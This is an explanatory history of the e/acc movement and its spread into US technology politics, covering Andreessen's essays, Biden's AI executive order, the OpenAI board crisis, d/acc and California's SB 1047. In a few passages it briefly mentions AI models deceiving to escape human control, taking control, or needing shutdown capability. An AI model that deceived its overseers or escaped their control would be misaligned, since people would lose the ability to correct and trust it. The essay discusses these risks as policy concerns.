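# How effective accelerationism (e/acc) went from Twitter meme to political influence, 2022 to 2025

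## What e/acc claims and how it spread on Twitter, May 2022 to September 2023

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible, and they want markets rather than governments to decide its course. A few pseudonymous Twitter accounts started the movement in May 2022, half as a joke. Its adherents call people who fear an AI catastrophe "doomers" and people who want to slow the technology down "decels". By 2025 the United States government had adopted positions close to theirs. The movement may have contributed to this, or officials may have reached similar positions for their own reasons.

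### The two halves of the name

The "effective" in e/acc mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. The founders of e/acc picked EA as their opponent because many EA members work on catastrophic risk from AI.

The other half comes from accelerationism, which goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land in the 1990s. Land treated capitalism as a force with its own direction that breaks up existing societies and may eventually discard human beings, and he wanted it to go faster. People with quite different politics adopted his ideas. According to *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, Twitter already had "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc" (unconditional) camps, and e/acc took its slash from their names. In arguments about AI, "accelerationist" now covers anyone who favours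 faster development with few rules, whether or not they identify with e/acc.

E/acc kept Land's notion of techno-capital, which treats technology and markets as one self-reinforcing process in which profits pay for better machines and better machines make new profits. It left out most of the menace. Land's older readers were not pleased. Xenogothic, a writer from that scene, dismissed e/acc in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". That is a fair description of e/acc's conclusions, though the founders reached them in an unusual way.

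### The founding posts

The founders of e/acc got to know one another during the Covid pandemic, when a handful of accounts held late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio feature. Nadia Asparouhova reports in *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay published in The New Atlantis in early 2024, that many of them worked at large technology companies, found their employers timid, and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. The best-known account, Beff Jezos, belonged to the physicist Guillaume Verdon, whom Forbes identified in December 2023. Verdon said in a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that he was working at Google and chose the name so that anyone curious would look towards Amazon.

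On 31 May 2022 the user @zestular, who also wrote as "swarthy", published a newsletter that defined effective accelerationism and distinguished it from both effective altruism and right-accelerationism. At about the same time @creatine_cycle posted "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys, nbd", tagging @zestular, @bayeslord and @BasedBeff, the account later known as @BasedBeffJezos. Know Your Meme preserves the post. Jezos's announcement was grander and invited readers to join "this new endeavour", though he has since admitted that it was a bit of a "shitpost". Several users replied by asking what e/acc was. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a frequent critic of the industry, called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers".

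On 10 July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave a fuller answer in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which sets out their reasoning as a long list of points. Verdon recalls writing it during his last two weeks of holiday before he founded Extropic, his computer-chip company.

### The argument from physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* opens with the origin of life. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that when energy flows steadily through matter, as sunlight does on Earth, the matter can fall into arrangements that absorb more of the energy and shed it as heat. These changes are hard to undo, so they accumulate into what looks like adaptation. England calls this dissipative adaptation. Jezos and bayeslord draw from it the much broader conclusion that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and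 converts it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to be useful).

The founders extend this principle to evolution, intelligence and capitalism. They argue that living things that copy themselves use up more free energy than things that do not, so evolution is a special case of the principle. Intelligence, in their account, is a quicker version of the same adaptation, because an organism that recognises patterns finds more resources. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people, and in a capitalist economy they compete for resources, which flow to the more useful ones. The founders therefore see capitalism as a form of intelligence that constantly rearranges civilisation to capture more energy. They want to speed this process towards its limit, which they call the "technocapital singularity".

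Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulating AI on a theorem in genetics. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. They apply this to societies, arguing that those with more variety adapt faster. In their view, a central authority reduces variety to make its job manageable. It also works from crude models and incomplete information, which gets worse as it passes up the hierarchy, and one corrupt person at the top can compromise the whole system. They conclude that the uses of a new technology should be discovered through the market.

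Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised in 1964 to rank civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses energy on the scale of a planet, Type II that of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. In Carl Sagan's version, the rating is K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts, so each whole step up requires ten billion times as much power. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives it a rating of about 0.73.

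The physics is shakier than it looks. Jezos and bayeslord derive their principle from a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", and there is no single theorem of that name. They have run together the Jarzynski equality, the Crooks fluctuation theorem and the separate fluctuation-dissipation theorem. Crooks's result, the nearest to what they need, compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

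P(forward, W) / P(reverse, −W) = e^((W − ΔF)/kT)

Here W is the work done on the system, ΔF the change in its free energy, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. The more work a process wastes, the less likely it is to be reversed. The equation does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they consume, and England's hypothesis concerns what matter can do under certain conditions. Fisher's theorem is similarly limited because it deals with inherited variation, and companies have no exact counterpart to genes.

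### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if e/acc's physics were sound, it would not tell anyone what to do. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader replied underneath with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, because the universe wills that her nutrients pass to younger living things. The doctor spends the appointment explaining nitrogen. The explanation may all be true, but it is no reason to let her die. Philosophers call this gap between facts and obligations the is-ought problem and associate it with David Hume.

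One of Verdon's two replies on Manifold was that physics supplies a better goal than happiness. He argued that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism will persist, so we should aim directly at persistence and measure it by how much free energy is captured. When critics ask why he wants to maximise suffering, he answers that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. But being measurable does not make something worth having. Verdon complains that a society bent on pleasure would end with slot machines and drugs, but one bent on energy use has the same problem, because his measure counts energy equally whatever it is used for.

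Verdon's other reply is the slogan "accelerate or die", meaning that those who hold back will lose to those who do not. Anyone who wants their family, ideas or country to last therefore has to keep up. This is the better argument because it doesn't assume a cosmic will, but it does depend on a forecast that rivals cannot agree to slow down together. Verdon supports that forecast with two serious political claims that don't rely on thermodynamics: China and the United States would both cheat on a pause, and any authority strong enough to stop them would be a tyranny.

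Two of Verdon's beliefs are also in tension, because progress that nobody could stop would not need a movement. He told Hsu that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress", but later in the same conversation he said that the world is far more steerable than people think, and that things would have gone badly without a counterweight to the doomers.

### Machines as successors

The founders' view of human survival alarmed people more than their physics did. Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Some of the founders, including Jezos, call themselves post-humanists and expect intelligence to move into machines in order to spread beyond the solar system. They dismiss the worry that these successors might be "zombies", clever but with no inner experience, by claiming without evidence that evolution would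 favour conscious minds. If consciousness used resources without aiding survival, selection would favour minds that lacked it.

In the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one contributor to the forum, where many people worried about AI gather, called the inference that they accept human extinction a smear. The contributor argued that Jezos values consciousness and expects more of it, so an AI that murdered everyone would count as a loss. Asparouhova reports that Jezos and bayeslord repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord called valuable "reliability engineering". They did not think it urgent. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres, a critic of both movements, quotes Verdon as giving an existential catastrophe from AI a "zero or near zero probability".

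In 2026, Hsu asked Verdon about people who want humans to remain at the centre, however splendid their replacement. Verdon called the wish natural, a bias that evolution selects for, and asked such people to step back from it. He said that humans who stay as they are will lose their fitness and die out, while others will alter their genes or merge with machines, and some minds will be wholly artificial. He expects all of this to happen and is "at peace" with it. He offered no guarantee that people will still be around, but he said that present-day AI systems have little drive to preserve themselves, and he hopes for a symbiosis in which AI helps people live longer and think better. He also warned that threatening to destroy machines could provoke the war that doomers fear.

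Verdon relies instead on competition. He argues that the worst outcome is one company or government having far stronger AI than everyone else, and that open-source software and many competing developers prevent this. The LessWrong contributor thought the real dividing line was whether one believes that markets align AI by themselves. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes this "blind faith in markets" as the most worrying part of e/acc, more so than its faith in technology. In 2026 Verdon softened his position a little, allowing that some central control is needed and that some AI regulation might be acceptable, while holding that no regulation is best for now.

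A reader can be persuaded by that worry about concentrated power without having an opinion on entropy. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the worry but favors a different policy. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a 2026 podcast debate, he defended "d/acc", a more careful acceleration meant to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. The technology critic Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, goes further and treats the philosophies of both e/acc and EA as thin cover for what the industry wanted anyway. She was probably right about many who adopted the e/acc label, since they could do so without reading anything about dissipative adaptation.

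### How the label spread

At first, e/acc hardly spread. Among the early posts that Know Your Meme collected, a June 2022 joke about an e/acc flag had a little over 200 likes after ten months, and two posts from October had about 170 and 200 after six months. These are selected examples, and Verdon remembers the July essay going viral, but they suggest an in-joke among people who already followed one another. There was also little written doctrine. Reletter's *Beff’s Newsletter*, a directory entry for the newsletter that carried the essay, lists two issues.

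E/acc suited Twitter. Anyone could add "e/acc" to their profile name in seconds, and every later post then advertised it. According to Studio Dirt, mockers called the suffix "pronouns for tech people". Curious people could also join Twitter Spaces to argue about the ideas. The message flattered engineers in particular. Jezos told one Space in 2023 that he had wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes", because he said too many engineers in large companies had learned to despise their own work. After years of public anger at the technology industry, this message also appealed to many people who did not work on AI.

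Verdon also said on Manifold that his approach was deliberate. By his account, Twitter's ranking rewarded furious disagreement as much as agreement, which pushed opinion on any subject to two extremes. He therefore played a character whose views were as far as possible from the prevailing one, and he posted up to a hundred times a day because long, careful posts got fewer readers. He said this years later and had an interest in seeming to have planned it. If his account is accurate, though, Beff Jezos's tweets are a poor guide to what Verdon thought.

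The method needed an opponent, and the founders may have exaggerated its influence. Verdon remembers EA and fear of AI as the Bay Area's only ideology, one that dominated every AI lab. In Asparouhova's milder account, the industry before late 2022 supported AI safety much as a rich financier might support the arts, with goodwill but little engagement.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months a quarrel among specialists had become public. On 11 March 2023 the two leading founders, still anonymous, debated AI safety on a technology podcast, Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a halt if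 they refused. More than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed at the outset. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that AI carried a risk of extinction. People who disliked these appeals now had a reason to look for a movement to join, and e/acc already existed. The musician Grimes had already warned the founders on a Twitter Space in March that their tone was driving nonprofits to press for regulation. "You are freaking people out," she told them.

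Wealthier supporters arrived in 2023. By late July, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, had put "e/acc" on their profiles, and the business press was writing about the movement. Asparouhova's list of sympathisers also includes Chris Prucha, a founder of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee, a founder of Intercom, and Jim O'Neill, an investor in science and former official, though only some of the people on it used the "e/acc" suffix.

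Nobody can say how many other adherents there were, because e/acc had no membership list, dues or test of belief. Some people used the suffix as a joke, some held the views without using it, and one person could run several anonymous accounts. An informal Twitter poll found adherents split about evenly between left and right, but it reached only those who happened to see it and chose to answer. By September 2023 the label had so many variants that a user could mock newcomers by demanding that they "name 10 e/acc forks".

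## The manifesto, the OpenAI crisis and the Forbes unmasking, October to December 2023

### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen did more than any other investor with "e/acc" on his Twitter profile to make it known elsewhere. His first long essay on AI, *Why AI Will Save the World*, drew little on the movement's ideas. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published it in June 2023. In it he rejected four common fears: that AI would kill everyone, flood society with harmful content, take all the jobs, or leave its owners with all the wealth. He accepted a fifth, that AI would help bad people do bad things, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with that. He then added a danger of his own, that China would get ahead, and ranked it above the rest.

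The essay's most influential argument was about motives. Economists tell a story about Prohibition in which Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers wanted it banned because they sold it illegally. Andreessen cast sincere AI safety campaigners as the Baptists, and companies that would profit if new rules kept competitors out as the bootleggers. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and that the result is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger.

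Andreessen had some grounds for suspicion, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had testified to Congress in May and welcomed regulation. But Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* that Andreessen's firm declined to name any of the big companies he had accused on a podcast of wanting "a government-protected cartel". Andreessen also had interests of his own, since he sat on the board of Meta, which gave its AI models away, and his firm invested in AI startups that would gain from light rules. He conceded that the Baptists are sometimes right, in which case knowing who profits from a rule doesn't settle whether we need it. He also wrote that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, but most people who fear AI don't think it has to come alive to be dangerous. They worry about systems that pursue a goal competently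 without wanting anything, as a chess program does.

Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October, presenting the argument as a creed in which many sentences begin "We believe". He called AI a "universal problem solver" and wrote that deaths it could have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, are "a form of murder". He left out the deaths that developing AI too quickly might cause, which is what the two sides disagree about.

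Andreessen said that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. He described a single campaign of demoralisation that had run for sixty years under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also counted monopolies, socialism, bureaucracy and regulatory capture as enemies. E/acc had mainly quarrelled with effective altruists, but Andreessen's list also targeted content moderators, environmentalists and corporate ethics departments, so it could appeal to readers who had never thought about AI catastrophe.

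He openly acknowledged his debt to e/acc. He credited Nick Land with the "techno-capital machine", declared a belief in accelerationism, and described the market as a form of intelligence, as Jezos and bayeslord had. The manifesto ends with an alphabetical list of more than fifty "patron saints", including John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first, but only because the @ sign sorts before the letter A.

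E/acc's founders professed no particular loyalty to biological life, and this had alarmed people more than anything else they said. Andreessen disagreed with them, writing that the machines work for us and that humans will always be "the masters of technology". He had expressed views otherwise similar to theirs long before e/acc existed, in *Why Software Is Eating the World* (2011) and *It's Time to Build* (2020), so he took more vocabulary than beliefs from the movement.

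Andreessen denied that his philosophy was political or utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both denials in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein thought the tone would backfire because contempt for society turns people against growth. He called such futurism "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

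### Biden's executive order

On 30 October, two weeks after the manifesto, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave accelerationists a specific policy to oppose. The order ran to about 20,000 words. Its strictest part relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It required the Commerce Department to demand reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023).

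The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it was. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system do harm.

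Until the department set its own criteria, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, noted that no company had yet deployed a model large enough to qualify. The order did not require a licence to train or release a model.

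The executive order caused so much resentment mainly because its critics feared for open models, whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models or stop users from removing the safeguards, so later rules against misuse might have made them impossible to release. The order only asked the Commerce Department to consult the public on the subject and report within 270 days. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, judged it good news on paper but said much depended on the details.

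Within days, Andreessen's firm sent Biden a letter whose signatories included Andreessen, his partner Martin Casado and Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Meta. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023), a supportive blog post by an engineer, summarised their concern as possible restrictions on open-source AI. The signatories also claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of seeing how AI models reach their conclusions. Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later admitted that this was false.

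The order also created a federal advisory board on AI safety, whose membership seemed to confirm the bootlegger theory. An op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, which a16z republished, complained that the AI companies on the board were either among the world's largest or had taken significant funding from those that were, and that all publicly favoured stronger regulation. This is decent evidence that large companies had better access to the government, but not that they wrote the order. Donald Trump repealed the order in January 2025, but that August Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, still recalled a period of executive orders that "chilled innovation".

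### The firing and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, so investors had no vote. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for a weekend. When Altman texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to later trial evidence described in Fortune (2026). The board then appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, hundreds of employees demanded Altman's return, and he was back within five days.

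Many commentators explained the OpenAI crisis as a battle between effective altruism (EA) and its opponents. The Daily Beast blamed EA for the firing. Pirate Wires, a newsletter friendly to the technology industry, put "Religious Fanatics" in the subtitle of *OpenAI, the Complete Story*. People who disliked the outcome gave a similar explanation. Scientific American's opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the outcome "a resounding victory" for effective accelerationists.

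Some evidence supported this reading. Three of the board's six members, Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that two of the three outsiders, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the EA movement. In October Toner had published a paper that praised the caution of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI insisted that none of its directors were effective altruists, which The Daily Beast considered plainly untrue.

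Later evidence points to a different cause. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or "the pace of development". OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion and published only the summary. But sworn testimony in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, largely supports it. Sutskever told the court that he had gathered evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors, RTÉ reported. Murati, who was not an EA campaigner either, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says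 Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Altman's honesty was also a safety issue, because directors cannot supervise safety if the chief executive misleads them. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Still, nothing in this record suggests that the board fired him to slow AI down.

EA did lose influence at OpenAI, whatever the directors' motives, because Toner and McCauley left the board while Adam D'Angelo, the third outsider, stayed. This resulted from pressure by Microsoft, with its money and computers, and by staff who threatened to leave, not from anything e/acc did. Altman was also an odd hero for accelerationists, since he had called for regulation and signed the statement that AI carried a risk of extinction. But the crisis gave newspapers a reason to explain EA and e/acc, both obscure movements, to their readers.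 The Columbia Journalism Review described the opponents of AI caution as "accelerationists" and named LeCun as their leader, so the word was already starting to include far more people than the e/acc crowd.

### Forbes identifies Beff Jezos

On 1 December, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. The reporter, Emily Baker-White, had matched details Jezos let slip about himself with public facts about Verdon, a Canadian specialist in quantum computing. Forbes then asked Catalin Grigoras, director of the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, to compare recordings of Jezos with talks Verdon had given under his own name. Grigoras arrived at a figure of 2,954,870 in favour of a match.

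Forensic scientists call such a figure a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | same speaker) / P(evidence | different speakers)

The result means that the similarities between the recordings were about three million times more probable if Verdon was speaking than if somebody else was. This is different from odds of three million to one that the speaker was Verdon. To get those odds, you multiply the ratio by the odds before anyone listened to the tapes. If Forbes had picked Verdon at random from ten million possible speakers, the chance that he was Jezos would be only about 23 per cent. If the biographical clues had already narrowed the field to a hundred people, it would be above 99.99 per cent. The clues therefore mattered as much as the voice. The seven-digit figure is also more precise than the method allows, since the result depends on the quality of the recordings and on which other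 voices the analyst uses for comparison.

Verdon confirmed that he ran the Beff Jezos account. He told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that his persona's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified", remarks that Studio Dirt repeated. While he was using the account to urge the world to build AI faster, he was also preparing to sell hardware for it through his company, Extropic, which had raised $14.1 million. Extropic designs chips that use the random thermal motion of electrons to do calculations for AI.

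Forbes said that naming Verdon was in the public interest because Jezos was gaining influence. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires and an executive at Peter Thiel's investment firm Founders Fund, replied the next day. In Pirate Wires (2023), he called the article a "dox", meaning that it exposed someone's legal name against their wishes. He described Verdon as a man with an early-stage startup, 50,000 followers and very little power, who had given his interview "under extreme emotional duress". Solana also objected that Baker-White had hinted at a connection with white supremacy, and he believed that her real targets were Andreessen and Garry Tan. He had seen some of her emails and reported that she and her editors had discussed the decision beforehand. He took this as proof that doxing was Forbes policy, but careful editors would also be expected to discuss such a decision.

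Verdon had more influence than his follower count suggests. Six weeks before the Forbes article, one of the best-known investors in the United States had named his account as a patron saint, and Solana himself called him the movement's unofficial leader. Solana was right that 50,000 followers is not many, and that people have good reasons to write under pseudonyms, including fear of their employers. But Verdon's conflict of interest as the founder of an AI chip startup is a better argument for publishing his name than his influence. Forbes could perhaps have reported that Jezos ran such a startup without naming him, but there were few such founders, and others would soon have worked out who he was.

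### What the publicity did

The exposure made Verdon more public. The next day he posted a photograph of himself under his real name, and The New Atlantis reproduced it. On 10 December Kevin Roose profiled the movement in The New York Times under the headline "This A.I. Subculture's Motto: Go, Go, Go". On 29 December Lex Fridman, whose podcast has a very large audience, introduced Verdon as the creator of effective accelerationism.

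At the Reagan National Defense Forum, the day after the Forbes article, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo linked "effective acceleration" with Silicon Valley's old motto "move fast and break things". "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous," she said. Her department would collect the reports under Biden's order. The quotation comes from a hostile op-ed in The National Interest, *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*, which argued that if AI was so dangerous, the United States had all the more reason to stay ahead of China.

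Four days after Raimondo's speech, Casado presented the investors' case at a Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he put "The Threat of AI Doomerism" near the top and argued that alarmists offered little or no data and would provoke rules that stifled innovation. He had adopted e/acc's insult, but Andreessen had made the same complaint about evidence in June, before the manifesto.

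### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin had already proposed a middle position, d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He later defended it in a debate with Verdon. Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delay does harm, but he considered AI a special case because it could produce minds that surpass ours and take control. He put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 10 per cent. He was equally wary of some safety advocates' proposal that one trusted body control the most powerful systems, because that body could become a tyranny.

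The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, and also for decentralisation, democracy and "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. Buterin wanted to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples included better ventilation against airborne disease, more secure software, and tools that let the public correct false claims online. He argued that if people could defend themselves easily, they would need less protection from a central authority, and fewer would be tempted to create one.

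Developing AI only for defence is difficult because a general-purpose model can also help attackers. One that finds flaws in software is useful both to the company that wants to repair them and to the thief who wants to get in. Andreessen had also recommended using AI for defence in his June essay, so he and Buterin agreed on more than their labels suggest. They differed over markets, as Buterin argued that the pursuit of profit alone would not produce enough defensive technology and that people would have to choose it deliberately.

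## Technology investors enter national politics, 2024

In December 2023, two months after Andreessen published his manifesto, his partner Ben Horowitz announced that their firm, a16z, would start funding politicians. He promised to back candidates who wanted an "optimistic, technology-enabled future" and to oppose "misguided" regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024).

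The first large donations had little to do with AI. A week after Horowitz's announcement, the firm said it was giving money to Fairshake, a super PAC that supports or opposes candidates according to their views on cryptocurrency. (A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates.) By May 2024 the firm had given Fairshake and its sister funds $47 million, according to a16z crypto's *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, reported in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024) that Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democrats, in their primaries.

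### The Little Tech Agenda

On 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which set out what they wanted from government. "Little Tech" meant startups, as opposed to the largest technology companies. Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support any politician who helped startups, regardless of party or other opinions.

The two investors' central argument was about regulatory capture, which Andreessen had cited against AI rules in 2023. They now extended the argument to the whole economy, blaming regulatory capture for slow productivity growth and the high prices of housing, education and health care.

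They listed six complaints, with one line about AI. They said regulators were getting permission to treat AI as they had already treated blockchain, with investigations and threats. The other complaints concerned crypto itself, pressure on banks to drop certain startups, defence contracts that favoured old suppliers, a proposed tax on unrealised gains, and officials who stopped large companies from buying small ones. They also asked for more nuclear power, more automated factories and more skilled immigration. They did not mention e/acc, entropy or techno-capital. They argued from national strength, saying that American technology pays for the economy and the armed forces.

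The complaint about blocked acquisitions shows the firm's financial interest most clearly. A venture capital fund makes money when its startups go public or are bought by bigger companies, so a government that blocks those purchases cuts the fund's profits. But selling a startup to Google makes Google larger, which conflicts with the campaign's opposition to big incumbents. Karpf was right that the agenda served the firm's interests, but that doesn't make every item in it wrong. Plenty of people who own no startups also want nuclear power and skilled immigrants.

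### The case for Trump

On 16 July, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz released a 90-minute podcast endorsing Donald Trump. Their reasons concerned taxes, AI and crypto, according to Fortune (2024).

President Biden's Treasury had proposed an annual 25 per cent tax on people worth more than $100 million. It would cover unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of things people own but haven't sold. If investors valued a founder's stake at $200 million one year and $300 million the next, the founder could owe about $25 million in cash without having sold a share. Andreessen called the tax "the final straw". He said founders would have to keep selling pieces of their companies to pay it, talented people would take jobs at Google instead, and venture capital would end.

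The Treasury had partly addressed this objection. Under its plan, people who held more than 80 per cent of their wealth in assets not traded on a market could defer the tax on those assets' gains until they sold them, and pay an extra charge then. Many founders would have qualified. Congress had not passed the tax and showed little sign of doing so.

Andreessen said that Biden's executive order on AI would create an "OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries, though the order required no licences. He also described a meeting at which White House officials allegedly told the two investors that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. Andreessen said he could not tolerate the possibility of linear algebra becoming a state secret. The story rests on his account of a private conversation,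 and the threat would have been hard to carry out because every engineering student learns linear algebra.

Their third grievance was against the Securities and Exchange Commission, which they accused of going outside the law to crush the crypto industry case by case. They did not mention, as Fortune pointed out, that regulators had become stricter after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in a criminal fraud in late 2022, or that venture capital firms had helped start the run on Silicon Valley Bank a few months later.

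Republicans had already promised much of what the investors wanted on AI. In their 2024 platform, quoted in Fortune (2024), they pledged to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". They said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" and instead offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump had begun signalling that he would scrap it. Andreessen and Horowitz therefore endorsed a candidate who had already taken their side on this point, although Andreessen had appeared at a Trump fundraiser in June and may have lobbied him before the endorsement.

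### What they gave

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to Right for America, a super PAC supporting Trump in swing states, according to Federal Election Commission filings that Bloomberg examined. Andreessen gave another $844,600, the legal maximum, to Trump's campaign and the Republican Party. Andreessen and Horowitz were important donors to Right for America but not its main ones. Isaac and Laura Perlmutter, whose fortune comes from Marvel Entertainment, gave it $25 million over the same year.

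Their firm's $47 million for crypto politics was about eight times what the filings then showed the two men giving to Trump and his party. Fortune (2024) put each founder's giving at more than $24 million by July, but that figure credits each man with half of the firm's donations to Fairshake. a16z crypto warns that the commission's database can list the firm's gifts again under the founders' names, so adding up all the entries can count the same money twice.

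Horowitz then hedged by telling employees in October that he and his wife, Felicia, would make a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he called her a great friend of more than ten years and was encouraged by their conversations, but he did not claim to know or endorse her policies. LittleSis, a database of political connections, lists $2.5 million from Horowitz to Black PAC, which works to raise turnout among Black voters. The amount equals what he gave to the pro-Trump group, and it may be the gift he promised.

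### California's SB 1047

During the presidential campaign, accelerationists also fought SB 1047, a California bill to prevent AI from causing disasters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. He wanted to make developers legally responsible for taking care, which went further than the reports Biden's order had asked them for.

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the operations threshold matched the one in Biden's order. At one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, 10²⁶ operations would cost $100 million. At half that price, a developer could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations for the same amount, so the bill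 would have covered fewer models of a given size as computing became cheaper. From 2027, a state agency could revise the operations threshold, but it could adjust the cost threshold only for inflation.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that an AI system committed with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

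From 2026, developers would also have needed an outside audit every year. They would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and could not have punished employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that just met the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, plus damages.

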